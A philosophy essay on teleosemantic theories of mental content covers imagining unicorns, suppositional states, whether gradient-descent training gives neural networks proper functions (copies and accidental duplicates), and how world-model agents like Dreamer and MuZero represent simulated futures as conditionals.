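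In *Are We Free to Imagine What We Choose?*, Munro and Strohminger handle lookalikes differently. In one example, a friend shows you round Cambridge and points out Trinity College, but tells you it is King's College. Later you try to imagine King's on fire, and the image that comes to mind is the one you stored that day. They argue that you have imagined Trinity on fire, whatever you intended. On their account, an image by default represents the thing in your experience that it came from, much as a photograph does. You can override the default by deciding to use the image for something else, as you might paste a photograph of Trinity into a collage of a fictional town.

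Munro and Strohminger also allow that people can combine parts of several remembered things to represent something they have never perceived, which seems right for unicorns. But an intention to use an image for a unicorn is already about unicorns, so anyone who hopes to explain content without presupposing it will also want to explain how the intention got its content. Munro and Strohminger don't try to explain this, and their account doesn't require it.

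### Combining old parts by a rule

A functional theorist can try to build the new content from old parts. Millikan's derived proper functions already cover new items, such as a chameleon's new skin pattern. Hundertmark (2021) similarly points out in *Explaining how to perceive the new* that whether a heart rate is a malfunction doesn't depend on whether that exact rate has occurred before.

The theory can use Millikan's mapping rules, which apply to sentences as well as bee dances, to get from a new function to a new content. Replacing "Fred" with "Ginger" in a sentence about Fred changes who the sentence is about and keeps the rest of its meaning. Papineau can use a similar idea for desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Selection can't have favoured that desire, but Papineau could say that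 its concepts get their contents from their roles in other beliefs and desires, and that John has recombined them.

For the unicorn, the explanation would go roughly like this:

1. The brain has states that stand for horses, for horns, and for one thing's being attached to another at a certain place. They have these contents because of how people have used them in dealing with real horses, real horns and so on.
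2. A mechanism joins such states according to a rule. If *a* stands for As, *b* stands for Bs and *r* stands for a relation R, then the compound of *a*, *r* and *b* represents an A that stands in R to a B.
3. People have this mechanism because compounds that follow the rule have been useful, for example in recognising a goat by its horns or in working out whether a wardrobe would fit under a sloping ceiling.
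4. The same mechanism and the same rule produce the compound for a horse with a horn on its forehead. So the compound represents such an animal, even though there has never been one.

The existence of such a mechanism is an empirical assumption. Nanay notes that early visual areas represent contours and colours without assigning them to objects, and says that how the brain combines these into a whole image is a complicated question.

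Another problem is determining which rule the mechanism has the function of following. Hundertmark describes a toy visual system that fires at *x*²/20,000 hertz in response to light of *x* nanometres (18 hertz at 600 nanometres). Suppose that none of its ancestors ever encountered light of 479 nanometres. Then the ancestors' responses also fit a rule that gives a different rate at 479 nanometres and the same rates everywhere else. Similarly, the record of useful compounds fits a rule on which the horse-and-horn compound represents something other than a unicorn. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* lists the ability to represent new states of affairs among the things that critics think standard teleosemantics has difficulty explaining.

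One reply, inspired by Millikan, is that the function follows the simplest rule that fits. Hundertmark rejects this and equates functions with the manifestations of dispositions that made a difference to evolutionary success. As I understand the idea, selection favoured the ancestors for a general disposition that also covers cases that never came up. This seems promising for combining parts because, if people's ancestors benefited from a general ability to join what they knew about shapes and positions, we don't need a separate history for each combination.

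Another worry is that a unicorn may be more than a horse with a horn, since someone could glue a horn onto a horse without making a unicorn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that building the concept of a unicorn from concepts of horses, horns and foreheads faces notorious difficulties, including Saul Kripke's point that people can think about something while being wrong or ignorant about what it is like. So the combining rule may only produce the content that there is a horse with a horn on its forehead. To make this a picture of a *unicorn*, the person might also have to connect it with the word or the stories, though that still leaves much less to explain than we started with.

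### A new content is not yet a new standard of correctness

The combining rule explains the picture's content fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the picture isn't defective. Someone who sees the horse with the false horn may come to believe that there is a unicorn in the field. The rule explains the content of that belief just as well, but the belief is defective because it is false.

Derived functions alone may even give the wrong standard. A chameleon's pattern fails if it doesn't hide the chameleon where it is sitting. Similarly, if the combining mechanism's only function were to produce compounds that match what is there, every pictured unicorn would be a failure. The mechanism must therefore have another function that it can perform when nothing matches the compound. A suppositional use would be enough. In this use, a state helps by leading to the consequences of a condition, whether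 or not the condition holds. Picturing the wardrobe under the ceiling can help in this way before anyone has moved it. Picturing a unicorn may never help anyone, but the picture could still get its standard from the general function of the mechanism that produced it. The same is true of Penny and Priya's game, so we no longer have to find a benefit that depends on pirates.

Brakel (2002), in *Phantasy and Wish*, tries to specify a function of this kind within Millikan's theory. Brakel is interested in what Freud called primary process thinking, in which a person represents things without checking them against reality. She calls such states phantasies and gives three Normal conditions for a phantasy that *p*:

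- *p* does not hold at the time of the phantasy.
- *p* does hold at some later time.
- When *p* holds later, the earlier phantasy turns out to have been useful practice for it.

Her main examples come from play. A young dog play-fights with a companion who is not an enemy, and is better prepared to fight a real one later.

On this account, phantasies don't need to be true when they occur, and one that happens to be true at the time doesn't meet the Normal conditions. But *p* must still hold later, and pictured unicorns never meet that condition. Brakel says that phantasies outside their Normal conditions still have content, as false beliefs do, but a picture of a unicorn would then fall short in much the way that a false prediction does, which seems wrong. In a note, Brakel allows that other phantasies might have other functions, such as providing material for creative thought. This fits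 unicorns better, but a Normal explanation of creative thought wouldn't involve real unicorns, so it couldn't give the picture its content.

The natural solution is to separate two parts of the history. The history of the rule for combining parts would fix the content, and the history of how the system uses the compound would fix the standard of correctness. This is a real change to the theory, because in Millikan's and Papineau's accounts of descriptive representations, the condition a state represents is also the condition that has to hold for its use to succeed Normally.

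### Thinking of a cow because of some milk

Jerry Fodor's best-known example of a related problem is someone who sees milk and thinks of a cow. The milk caused the thought, but the thought isn't a mistake about the milk, and it doesn't mean "cow or milk". Fodor called this feature of meaning robustness. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998) explains it as the requirement that a mental symbol keep its meaning whatever causes it on a given occasion.

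The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* has a similar example where someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. This differs from mistaking a fox for a dog in bad light. A theorist can exclude the fox by considering only what causes the thought in good viewing conditions, but being asked a question is not abnormal. *Robustness without asymmetry* agrees with Fodor that a theory could solve the problem of error, as teleological theories try to do, without explaining robustness.

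Millikan's and Papineau's theories have an advantage here because they don't make content depend on whatever happens to cause a representation. They can explain why a vervet's eagle call still means an eagle when a cloud sets it off. But that call is false, whereas the thought about the cow keeps its meaning without being false. A functional theory therefore also has to allow a state to occur in the absence of what it represents when everything is working as it should.

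Many of these cases don't require a new kind of state. The person who sees the milk may be thinking that milk comes from cows. The concept of a cow is then part of a true belief, which doesn't require a cow to be nearby. But suppose the milk leads them to picture a cow standing in the kitchen. The content is then complete and false, yet they haven't made a mistake. To explain this, the theory needs a use in which false contents are acceptable, and a reason why the cow part keeps its content in that use. The reason could be the same as for the rat's place cells, since picturing the wardrobe under the ceiling would also be useless if the picture stood for something else.

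### Do we need a separate attitude of imagining?

In *Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan (2020) argues that imagining is just the use of more basic states, mainly beliefs, desires and intentions. He starts from Fred Dretske's slogan that if you can't make something, you don't know how it works. A recipe for a cake can't list a cake as an ingredient, and Langland-Hassan thinks theories that describe imagination as "belief-like" but distinct from belief make this mistake. He adds that AI research has given us rough recipes for something like memory, perception and reasoning, but that it is much less clear what a system would have to do to count as imagining.

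On this approach, a state that involves an image can be a belief or a judgement. When someone pictures a unicorn, they might be using an image to judge how unicorns look in stories. That judgement aims at truth, and it would be wrong if the pictured unicorn had two horns. The picture seemed exempt from truth only because we took its content to be that there is a unicorn here. This would be convenient for teleosemantics, which was designed for beliefs and desires.

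Some people will complain that this does away with imagination. Langland-Hassan replies that nobody would accuse a master baker of doing away with cakes by publishing recipes for them. I find this convincing, but there is a harder objection. Someone can picture a unicorn in their own garden without having any story in mind. They don't believe there is one, and they needn't believe there could be one, since they may never have considered the question or may think unicorns are impossible. It is therefore hard to say which belief their mental picture is supposed to be.

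The best reply is probably that the recipes also include intentions and decisions. A person who makes up a scene decides what is in it, as a novelist does, and then judges what else would be there given that decision. There is no further fact about the garden for them to get wrong. This is plausible for deliberate picturing, but less so for a scene that simply comes to mind, or for a small child absorbed in being a dinosaur. Brakel quotes David Velleman's view that children imagine before they believe, and that we should think of belief as a kind of imagining that reality constrains. If that is right, Langland-Hassan is wrong to explain imagining in terms of belief, because belief should be explained in terms of imagining. But a child who plays at being a dinosaur also walks around the furniture and comes when there is food, so it presumably has some beliefs already, and the example doesn't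 show that imagining came first.

If Langland-Hassan is right, teleosemantics can explain human imagining without suppositional content or any other new kind of attitude. It would still need something like the rule for combining parts, because a belief about how unicorns look in stories is as much about unicorns as the picture is.

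## A trained network, its copy and an accidental duplicate

The explanation of how a mental picture can be of a unicorn relied on the history of the mechanism that combines the picture's parts. An artificial network has no ancestors that dealt with horses or horns, but it has a training history. Whether teleosemantics applies to AI depends on whether training can give a network proper functions.

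Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a bank that trains a network on thousands of past loans to flag applicants who are likely to default. Suppose the engineers copy the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, to a second computer, and a random number generator happens to produce the same weights. For a network with only a million 16-bit weights, the chance of this coincidence is one in 2 to the power of 16 million. It will never happen, but the case helps separate what a network does from how it came about. All three networks flag the same applicants, and any test of their activations would give the same results, so any difference in their functions must come from their histories.

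### How training changes a network

Training relies on a number called the loss, which measures how far a network's outputs are from the right ones. For the bank, the right outputs depend on which past borrowers defaulted. The network starts with random weights. A program then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If w is the list of weights, L(w) is the loss, ∇L(w) is the list of slopes and η is a small number that sets the size of the step, then:

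new w = w − η∇L(w)

The program repeats this many times with different examples. This procedure is called gradient descent because it resembles walking downhill by always following the slope.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce errors tend to persist, much as traits that help an organism do, so the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar view from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who describe training as selection through learning.

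Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas gradient descent changes weights in a direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this doesn't matter, because in both cases there is a clear goal and a difference between pursuing it normally and abnormally. They seem right that randomness doesn't matter, since Millikan's definition of proper function doesn't mention how new variants arise. A more serious difference is that natural selection selects among the members of a population, while gradient descent adjusts one network. The program calculates what small changes to the weights would do, but it never builds the worse networks that other changes would have produced, so the trained network hasn't beaten any rivals.

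Some mathematical results connect gradient descent with natural selection. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a proof that randomly mutating a network's weights approximates gradient descent with added noise. It also describes work by Kucharavy and colleagues on evolutionary algorithms based on a model from population genetics. In the limit, these algorithms are equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a sample of the examples. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes learning and natural selection with a single law. But these results only show that selection could have taken a network along much the same path. A random number generator could in principle produce the same sequence of weights, and those weights wouldn't have persisted because of anything they did.

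Justin Garson's theory of function is more helpful here because it doesn't require reproduction. Garson proposes that differential retention is enough, so a thing can have a function because it did something that explains why it persisted when other members of its population did not. For example, some connections in a developing brain persist at the expense of others, though connections don't reproduce. Garson requires a population because otherwise hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach would have functions.

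A single network may contain a population of mechanisms. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where nine plus five is two. At first the network memorised its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle, and the memorising parts then disappeared. The training penalised large weights, so keeping a mechanism that no longer reduced errors incurred a penalty. Each mechanism therefore persisted or disappeared because of what it did, much as in Garson's case of the developing brain.

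This suggests that the parts of a network have functions, as the whole does. Saying that a part's function is to reduce the loss is too general to be informative, like saying that a kidney's function is to aid survival. To find out what an activation represents, we need to know how the mechanism that produces or uses it reduced the loss. Even then, having a function may not be enough for content. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) stresses that a system must perform its function by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The bank's network plausibly meets this condition, since its loss depended on whether real people repaid their loans. It is less clear whether a network that only predicts text meets it.

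Someone who rejects Garson's proposal could still accept that training confers functions. On Shea's theory, learning from feedback confers them directly, whether or not it resembles natural selection. This includes learning from failures and near misses as well as successes. A rat, for example, can learn to reach a hidden platform in a pool because not reaching it is unpleasant. This suits gradient descent, which corrects a network according to how wrong it was. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's theory to language models, treating training history as a source of the conditions under which a model succeeds.

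Millikan's derived functions don't get us far with general-purpose learning, as Shea explains. Engineers have copied training programs because those programs produce good networks, so perhaps a network derives its function from the program, as a chameleon's pattern derives its function from the mechanism that made it. But someone who often hears a loon, a bird with a distinctive song, may learn to recognise the song from its opening notes. If the learning mechanism has only the general function of finding patterns, that function doesn't determine whether the new state represents loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound. Gradient descent is at least as general, because the same program can train a network to assess loans or to play chess. The more specific functions have to come from what happened in training.

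### The copy

The copied network was never trained itself, but it fits Millikan's definition rather well. A heart has the function of pumping before its first beat, because it is a copy of earlier hearts that pumped. The copy is closer to this biological case than the original network is, since the original was not copied from a finished network. Almost every AI system that people use is also a copy. Companies run many copies of a language model at once, and each one loads its weights from a file. If copying removed functions, almost none of the systems people use would have any functions.

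Millikan's definition requires that the copy exist because earlier items performed the function. The copy meets this requirement if the engineers made it because the network worked. But a backup program might copy everything on the disk, including networks that failed. The backup program explains why there is a second file, but not why the file contains these weights rather than others. The explanation for the weights is still what they did in training, which is presumably the part of the history that matters.

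Shea's definition of learned functions is harder to apply to the copy, because it concerns how learning shaped a system's own dispositions. But Shea says that behaviour a person picks up by imitation, without feedback, may have a function because of its history in the person's social group. A copied network could have functions in a similar way, and copying a file is much more exact than imitation.

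Retraining can make the original and the copy differ in meaning. In Cappelen and Dever's story, the bank retrains its network to give more weight to mistakes that cost more money. The network may then be wrong more often about who will default, but it makes fewer expensive mistakes. Cappelen and Dever suggest that its "yes" now means "safe from costly default" rather than "safe from default", in which case it isn't making more errors. If the bank retrained only the copy, the same output would mean different things on the two computers.

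### Functions that come from designers

It may be simpler to say that the network's functions come from the engineers, who built it to find likely defaulters. Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose: its designers' intentions, whatever promotes the system's survival, or the goals of the humans and the AI taken together. They don't choose among the three.

Shea accepts that designed systems have functions, but does not use those functions to explain where content ultimately comes from, because they depend on the designers' thoughts. An engineer who intends a flag to mean "likely to default" must already be able to think about defaulting. The flag gets its content from the engineer, much as the dot for Cardiff on a map gets its content from the people who make and read maps. The dot does represent Cardiff, but the map doesn't think about Cardiff, and a network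 that got all its content this way wouldn't think about what it represents either.

Training and the engineers' intentions usually agree, so they are easy to confuse, but they can differ when someone makes a mistake. Suppose a clerk recorded everyone who paid late as a defaulter, and the network was trained on those records. The engineers intended it to flag only defaulters, but training favoured weights that flag late payers too. Flagging a late payer is then an error by the standard of the engineers' intentions but correct by the standard of training.

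The engineers' choice of loss is part of the network's history, but it doesn't make the functions from training borrowed as well, because we can explain why the weights persisted without saying what anyone intended. The clerk's records shaped the network regardless of what the engineers believed about them. Similarly, someone who rewards a dog for sitting has an intention, but the dog keeps sitting because sitting brought food.

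Designers' intentions explain even less about what happens inside a network. Cappelen and Dever imagine that the bank eventually uses its overall financial health as the feedback. The new network makes good decisions, but nobody can say which features of an application it responds to. The engineers have intentions about the bank's profits, but not about particular patterns of activation. Any simulation inside a network must therefore get its content from something other than the designers' intentions, unless a designer built a component to simulate something.

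### The accidental duplicate

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by sheer chance, producing an exact physical duplicate of a person. This creature, now known as Swampman, would walk and talk like the original but would have no evolutionary history and no past of its own. The random network is in a similar position. It has never been trained, it isn't a copy of anything and nobody designed it. On Millikan's definition it has no proper functions, so its flags represent nothing, although they are the same flags that the trained network produces. (An ordinary language model is not in this position, because it lacks an evolutionary history but not a history of training.)

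Many critics of teleosemantics think this verdict is absurd. Millikan's defence, as Shea reports it, is that human beings form a historical kind, united by common descent, so generalisations about human thoughts don't extend to Swampman except by accident. Shea replies that other generalisations about humans clearly extend to him, since he would fall off a cliff like anyone else, and that we need a reason to treat thoughts differently. This reply is stronger for networks. If we know that the duplicate has the same weights as the trained network, we know that it will produce the same outputs, so it is no accident when predictions based on the trained network are also right about the duplicate.

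Papineau's defence is that swamp creatures don't exist, so we would gain nothing by adopting a theory that covers them. Shea thinks this concedes too much, because it allows that a theory without history might explain actual creatures equally well. He argues instead that we use content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and at first nothing a swamp creature does counts as either. He compares two accidental systems. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little to one side, so objects glance off its hand. If a random change made Catcher behave like Misser, then without any history we couldn't say whether it had started to fail or to succeed at something else.

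On Shea's theory, an accidental duplicate can acquire functions by learning. Once a swamp monkey has reached for some grapes, eaten them and learned from the result, getting grapes is one of its functions and missing them is a failure. But engineers often fix a network's weights after training, before they put it to use. If the bank installed the random duplicate with fixed weights, no feedback would stabilise its behaviour. Nor could it get functions by helping itself to persist, since Shea allows this only for organisms. If the bank tried several random networks and kept the one that worked, that would be differential retention. Otherwise, the duplicate could do the same job as the copy for years without representing anything.

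Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by dropping history from the theory of functions. Timothy Schroeder requires the mechanism that produces a representation to be disposed to change it when it doesn't match the world. Nanay requires that the representation would contribute to the organism's fitness by carrying information about the world, though this is meant to apply only to representations that guide action. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Fabian Hundertmark argues that such theories face a choice about the circumstances in which these things would happen:

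- They can use the organism's actual circumstances. But then content is too easy to lose. On Schroeder's theory, a blindfold would deprive a person's visual states of content, because the visual system could no longer correct them. Yet people can visualise things in complete darkness.
- They can use standard circumstances, with enough light, healthy eyes and a brain that works properly. But standard circumstances are plausibly those in which everything works as designed, and in biology design depends on past selection. So the theory brings history back in.

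Hundertmark thinks the best solution is to base functions on what things of a certain type do, though it is hard to say which things belong to a type without referring to their history. We could group networks by type without using history by putting all those with the same weights together, but they would all respond to an applicant in the same way, so we could never learn which responses were errors by comparing them.

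### Loosening theories that were built for people

Cappelen and Dever agree that content depends on a system's history and surroundings as well as its internal computations, but they argue that existing theories of this kind are too closely tied to human beings. They propose removing the details peculiar to people and keeping the more general pattern. They warn against removing too much, since saying only that content depends on some relation to the environment would be uninformative.

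Reproduction and random mutation look like details we can remove, because learning in animals already does without them. Removing the requirement that a thing persisted because of what it did would do much more damage to the theory, because this requirement distinguishes a heart's pumping from its thumping. The random duplicate doesn't meet this requirement, so loosening the theory enough to include gradient descent doesn't commit us to including the duplicate.

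To decide how far to go, Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the theory that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. They adapt this principle from Timothy Williamson, who applies it to the knowledge of whoever is being interpreted. The principle has no obvious implication for the duplicate. The bank would do just as well reading the duplicate's flags the way it reads the original's, which is a reason to give them the same content. But it is debatable whether the bank would gain knowledge by trusting a machine that is right by chance.

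Cappelen and Dever's proposal also does not fully explain imagination. They suggest that a mental act attributes a property to a thing because the act has the function of producing judgements that guide action. But they also quote Scott Soames, who points out that we can represent something as red without committing ourselves to its being red, for example when we imagine it. An imagining that leads to no judgement would presumably have to get its content from other occasions when the same kind of act does lead to one. We can assume that such occasions occur in people, but not in a network.

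### Simulations that nothing uses

Suppose a researcher studies the bank's network with a probe, a small program trained to read information from another network's activations. The researcher finds a pattern that corresponds, month by month, to what would happen to an applicant's savings if she lost her job. She still has her job and may never lose it. The pattern seems to be a simulated future, which would make it a good candidate for content that is not aimed at truth.

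If later parts of the network use the pattern to estimate the risk of default, and training preserved it because this reduced errors, then it has a function that it can perform even while the applicant still has her job. It would help in the way a supposition does. But the pattern could instead be a by-product, like the thumping of a heart. Training may have favoured certain weights because they help the network compare income with spending, and those weights may also happen to produce the pattern. In that case, no part of the network would have the function of using the pattern, and according to the theory it would have no content, however much it looked like a simulation.

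We can't determine which of these is true with a probe. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the problem with Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. But a powerful probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from that list. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

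Interventions like this are good evidence that a network uses a pattern now, but not that the pattern has the function of being used that way, because the same intervention would have the same effect on an accidental duplicate. For evidence about functions, researchers have to look at training. They can study this history more easily than biologists can study evolution, because engineers can save copies of a network throughout its training. Researchers can then check when a pattern first appeared, whether removing it at that stage would have increased the loss, and whether it later faded, as the memorising parts of Nanda's network did. Critics' complaint that historical theories depend on a history that is usually unknown therefore has less force here.

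By-products cause more trouble for states that are not aimed at truth than for ordinary representations. Suppose another pattern in the bank's network tracks the applicant's current income, but nothing uses it. Some philosophers think that carrying information can be enough for representation, and they could still say that this pattern represents her income. The simulated future can't represent her losing her job in the same way, because there is no such event for it to carry information about. If anything makes the simulated future represent a job loss, it is probably how the network uses that simulation.

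A simulation can have content without being useful. As with the picture of a unicorn, the general function of the mechanism that produces it can be enough. If training preserved a mechanism because its simulations usually improve the network's decisions, even a simulation that made no difference to a decision would have content. A similar pattern would have no content if training had preserved the weights that produced it for some other reason. Two equally useless patterns could therefore correspond to the same imaginary job loss even though only one of them represented it.

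## An agent that learns from simulated futures

A pattern in the bank's network could look like a simulated job loss and still be a by-product. That doubt is smaller when engineers deliberately build a component for simulation into a system. They train the component to predict how a situation changes when the system acts, and the system then learns or plans from the predictions. The component is called a world model, and a sequence of future states it generates without the system acting is called a rollout.

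Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent chooses actions and receives numerical rewards. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards.

### How a Dreamer agent learns

Agents in the Dreamer family do much of their learning in simulated rollouts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which consists of a world model, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state.

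Suppose the agent is playing a video game. At each moment *t* it receives an image x, and the world model compresses what it has seen into a state with two parts. One part, h, is a running memory. The other, z, summarises the current image, and the model can produce it in two ways:

- Memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where a_{t−1} is the last action
- With the image: the encoder produces z_t from h_t and x_t
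- Without the image: the dynamics predictor produces ẑ_t from h_t alone

The dynamics predictor therefore has to predict what the encoder would produce from the next image. Other parts of the world model reconstruct the image from the state and predict the reward.

The world model learns from recordings of the agent's own play. Its loss falls when the reconstructed image resembles the real one, when the predicted reward is right, and when the predictor's output is close to the encoder's. Another term, with a tenth of the weight, pushes the encoder's output towards the predictor's, which makes the states easier to predict.

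Once the predictor is reasonably accurate, the model can run without images:

1. The program picks a moment from the recordings, and the encoder turns it into a starting state.
2. The actor chooses an action.
3. The world model predicts the next state and its reward.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the prediction horizon of 16 steps. The critic estimates the rewards that would come after that.
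5. If an action led to more reward than the critic expected, the program adjusts the actor to make that action more likely.

The actor thus learns from events that never took place. But when the agent plays, it doesn't simulate anything and takes the action that the actor suggests. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this background planning, because the agent plans during training and can then act quickly. This is closer to Loren Frank's suggestion that replay updates a rat's map than to the idea that the rat compares routes before it sets off.

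### How well learning from rollouts works

Minecraft is a standard test because a player has to collect a long series of materials and tools before reaching a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps of play, without human examples.

The fourth version, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then improved its actor entirely inside the world model. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an agent built on a general vision-language model that learned by copying the recorded players. It got diamonds in 0.7% of the games, which is a low rate, but the task takes a human player about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

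They also tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier model they tested, a player could complete five, and the model tended to fill in large structures that the player hadn't built.

More recent systems use simulation when deciding what to do. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns to simulate and compare sequences of actions before it commits to one. One of its test environments is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. Through reinforcement learning, the agent learned to simulate only when needed and to consider more alternatives at critical points.

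Simulating futures can help or hurt an agent, depending on what it is trained to predict. In *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026), a navigation system without predicted future states had collisions in 18.05% of episodes. Training it to predict states in the format its own decision-making used reduced this to 13.45%, but training it to predict the features of a separate vision network raised it to 22.00%.

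### MuZero and states that needn't depict anything

DreamerV3's states have to contain enough information to reconstruct an image. MuZero, which plays chess, Go and Atari games, also has a world model, but its states don't have to meet this requirement. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they must predict the next reward, the value of the position (roughly, how much reward to expect from there on), and the action a search would select. MuZero runs this search while deciding on a move, simulating many sequences of actions and concentrating on the promising ones.

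A model of this kind can predict values correctly and still be wrong about what the agent would observe. The survey explains this with value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for given sets of ways of acting and value functions, if using the model gives the same values as using the environment. Many inaccurate models meet this condition when the sets are small, but fewer do as the sets grow, until only the true model is left. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest assumption, reducing MuZero's training loss also brings it closer to meeting a version of this condition.

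Suppose a robot with a MuZero-style model gets a penalty for collisions and no other reward. The model's state when the robot is 2 metres from a wall must differ from its state at 3 metres, because a collision would come after a different number of steps. But the model doesn't have to distinguish a brick wall from a glass one, or a wall from a parked van. The state at 2 metres seems to represent something like "two steps from a collision".

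The contrast with Dreamer is partly a matter of degree. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on reconstructing its inputs and much less on predicting reward. But Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents a Dreamer variant that doesn't reconstruct images, and *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that we should judge even Dreamer's states by whether they support behaviour. So we can't infer that a simulated state depicts a scene just because it belongs to a successful world model.

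### A robot, a wall and three steps forward

Suppose a robot is carrying a ladder and needs 3 metres of clear space to turn round. It is 5 metres from a wall. Its world model simulates three one-metre steps forward and reaches a state that its encoder would normally produce 2 metres from a wall. The robot scores this state badly and turns left. (DreamerV3 wouldn't choose an action in this way, but an agent that searches before acting could.)

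If the simulated state is a report on the present, it is false, because the robot is still 5 metres from the wall. It would be false in every successful simulation of a move towards the wall, so on Papineau's scheme this can't be its content. It doesn't work as a forecast either. The robot never gets to 2 metres from the wall, and it avoids getting there because the simulation performed its function.

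A conditional fits much better: if the robot took three steps forward, it would be 2 metres from the wall. A conditional like this can be true even though the robot turns left, and it can also be false. If the world model treats each step as half a metre, it predicts a distance of 5 − 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 metres. This false conditional explains why the robot judges the move safe, goes forward and gets its ladder stuck.

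The scheme can now assign a content to the simulated state, R. B is giving the option a low score, and E is keeping enough room to turn. B is a good response because of condition C, that three steps would leave the robot only 2 metres away. There is also a mapping rule, because different starting distances and numbers of steps lead to different simulated states, and the right response varies with them.

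One could make the same move for Dave's picture of his living room, but the objection was that it revises the ordinary conception of imagination. That objection is weaker here because we have no ordinary conception of a robot's rollouts.

Gan (2025), in *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence*, interprets a different kind of simulation in this way. Gan discusses systems that identify objects by what people can do with them, including one that recognises chairs. This system builds a three-dimensional model of an object from photographs and drops the model in a physics simulator to find out how it can stand stably. It then drops a simulated human figure onto the model. If the figure comes to rest in a sitting position at least once, the system classifies the object as a chair. Engineers set the system's thresholds using only 30 examples, and it classified about 97% of 300 test images correctly.

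Gan says these simulations are intended to represent what would happen if a person tried to sit on the actual object. Gan compares them to imagination that justifies beliefs, which Kind says must start from how things are and develop realistically. But Gan is cautious about the word "imagination", because the simulations seem purely mechanical and people also use imagination for fiction and for taking other people's perspectives. The word may just be a metaphor for a similarity in function. The chair system is a weaker case for teleosemantics than Dreamer, because engineers wrote its physics and its definition of a chair, so most of its content could come from them.

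### Do simulated states aim at truth after all?

If the conditional reading is right, simulated states are ordinary claims about what would happen, so they do aim at truth.

Dreamer's training supports this. The loss penalises the dynamics predictor whenever its prediction differs from the encoder's output for the next image. If training confers functions at all, one of the predictor's functions is to predict the next state correctly.

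Dreamer 4 is also designed to keep the agent's goals from biasing its predictions. The part of the network that receives the current task has access to the world model's states, but the world model has no access to the task. Hafner and colleagues say this is crucial because the task should influence the predictions only through the agent's actions. When training the predictions, they also exclude recordings selected for the player's success, since these would make the simulated futures too optimistic. Similarly, a person's thirst shouldn't strengthen their belief that there is water nearby.

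*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) adds a measure of doubt to Dreamer-type agents to estimate how far they should trust their own simulations. In a task with a simulated running cheetah, doubt fell during learning as the model's error fell. Doubting a simulated state would make little sense if there were nothing it could get wrong.

However, training compares predictions only with what followed actions that somebody took, so no image will correct a prediction about the three steps that the robot didn't take. As with the picture of a unicorn, one can appeal to a general disposition, here to predict the results of actions. This is less convincing for longer rollouts, because errors add up. If the model overestimates each step by 10 centimetres, it will be wrong by 30 centimetres after three steps and by 1.6 metres after 16. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through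 Video* (2026) also points out that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that the agent reaches only after its behaviour has changed.

MuZero has a similar weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating ways of acting that were not in its training data. The search partly makes up for this by favouring actions for which the model is more accurate. So MuZero can do well even though many of the conditionals its model could generate are false, because it rarely relies on them.

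### What the conditional leaves over

The conditional reading explains how a rollout can be wrong, but it doesn't explain the content of each state in the rollout. Nothing in the robot's final state corresponds to "if I took three steps forward". The state may include a memory of three steps, but it would include the same memory if the robot had really taken them. The conditional seems to belong to the whole rollout, which consists of the starting state, the actions and the result.

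Someone who says "if it rains, the match will be off" doesn't claim that it will rain or that the match will be off, yet both parts of the sentence have complete contents. Similarly, the robot's final state can represent being 2 metres from the wall without putting this forward as true. The conditional reading therefore still needs content that isn't aimed at truth, because the parts of the conditional have such content.

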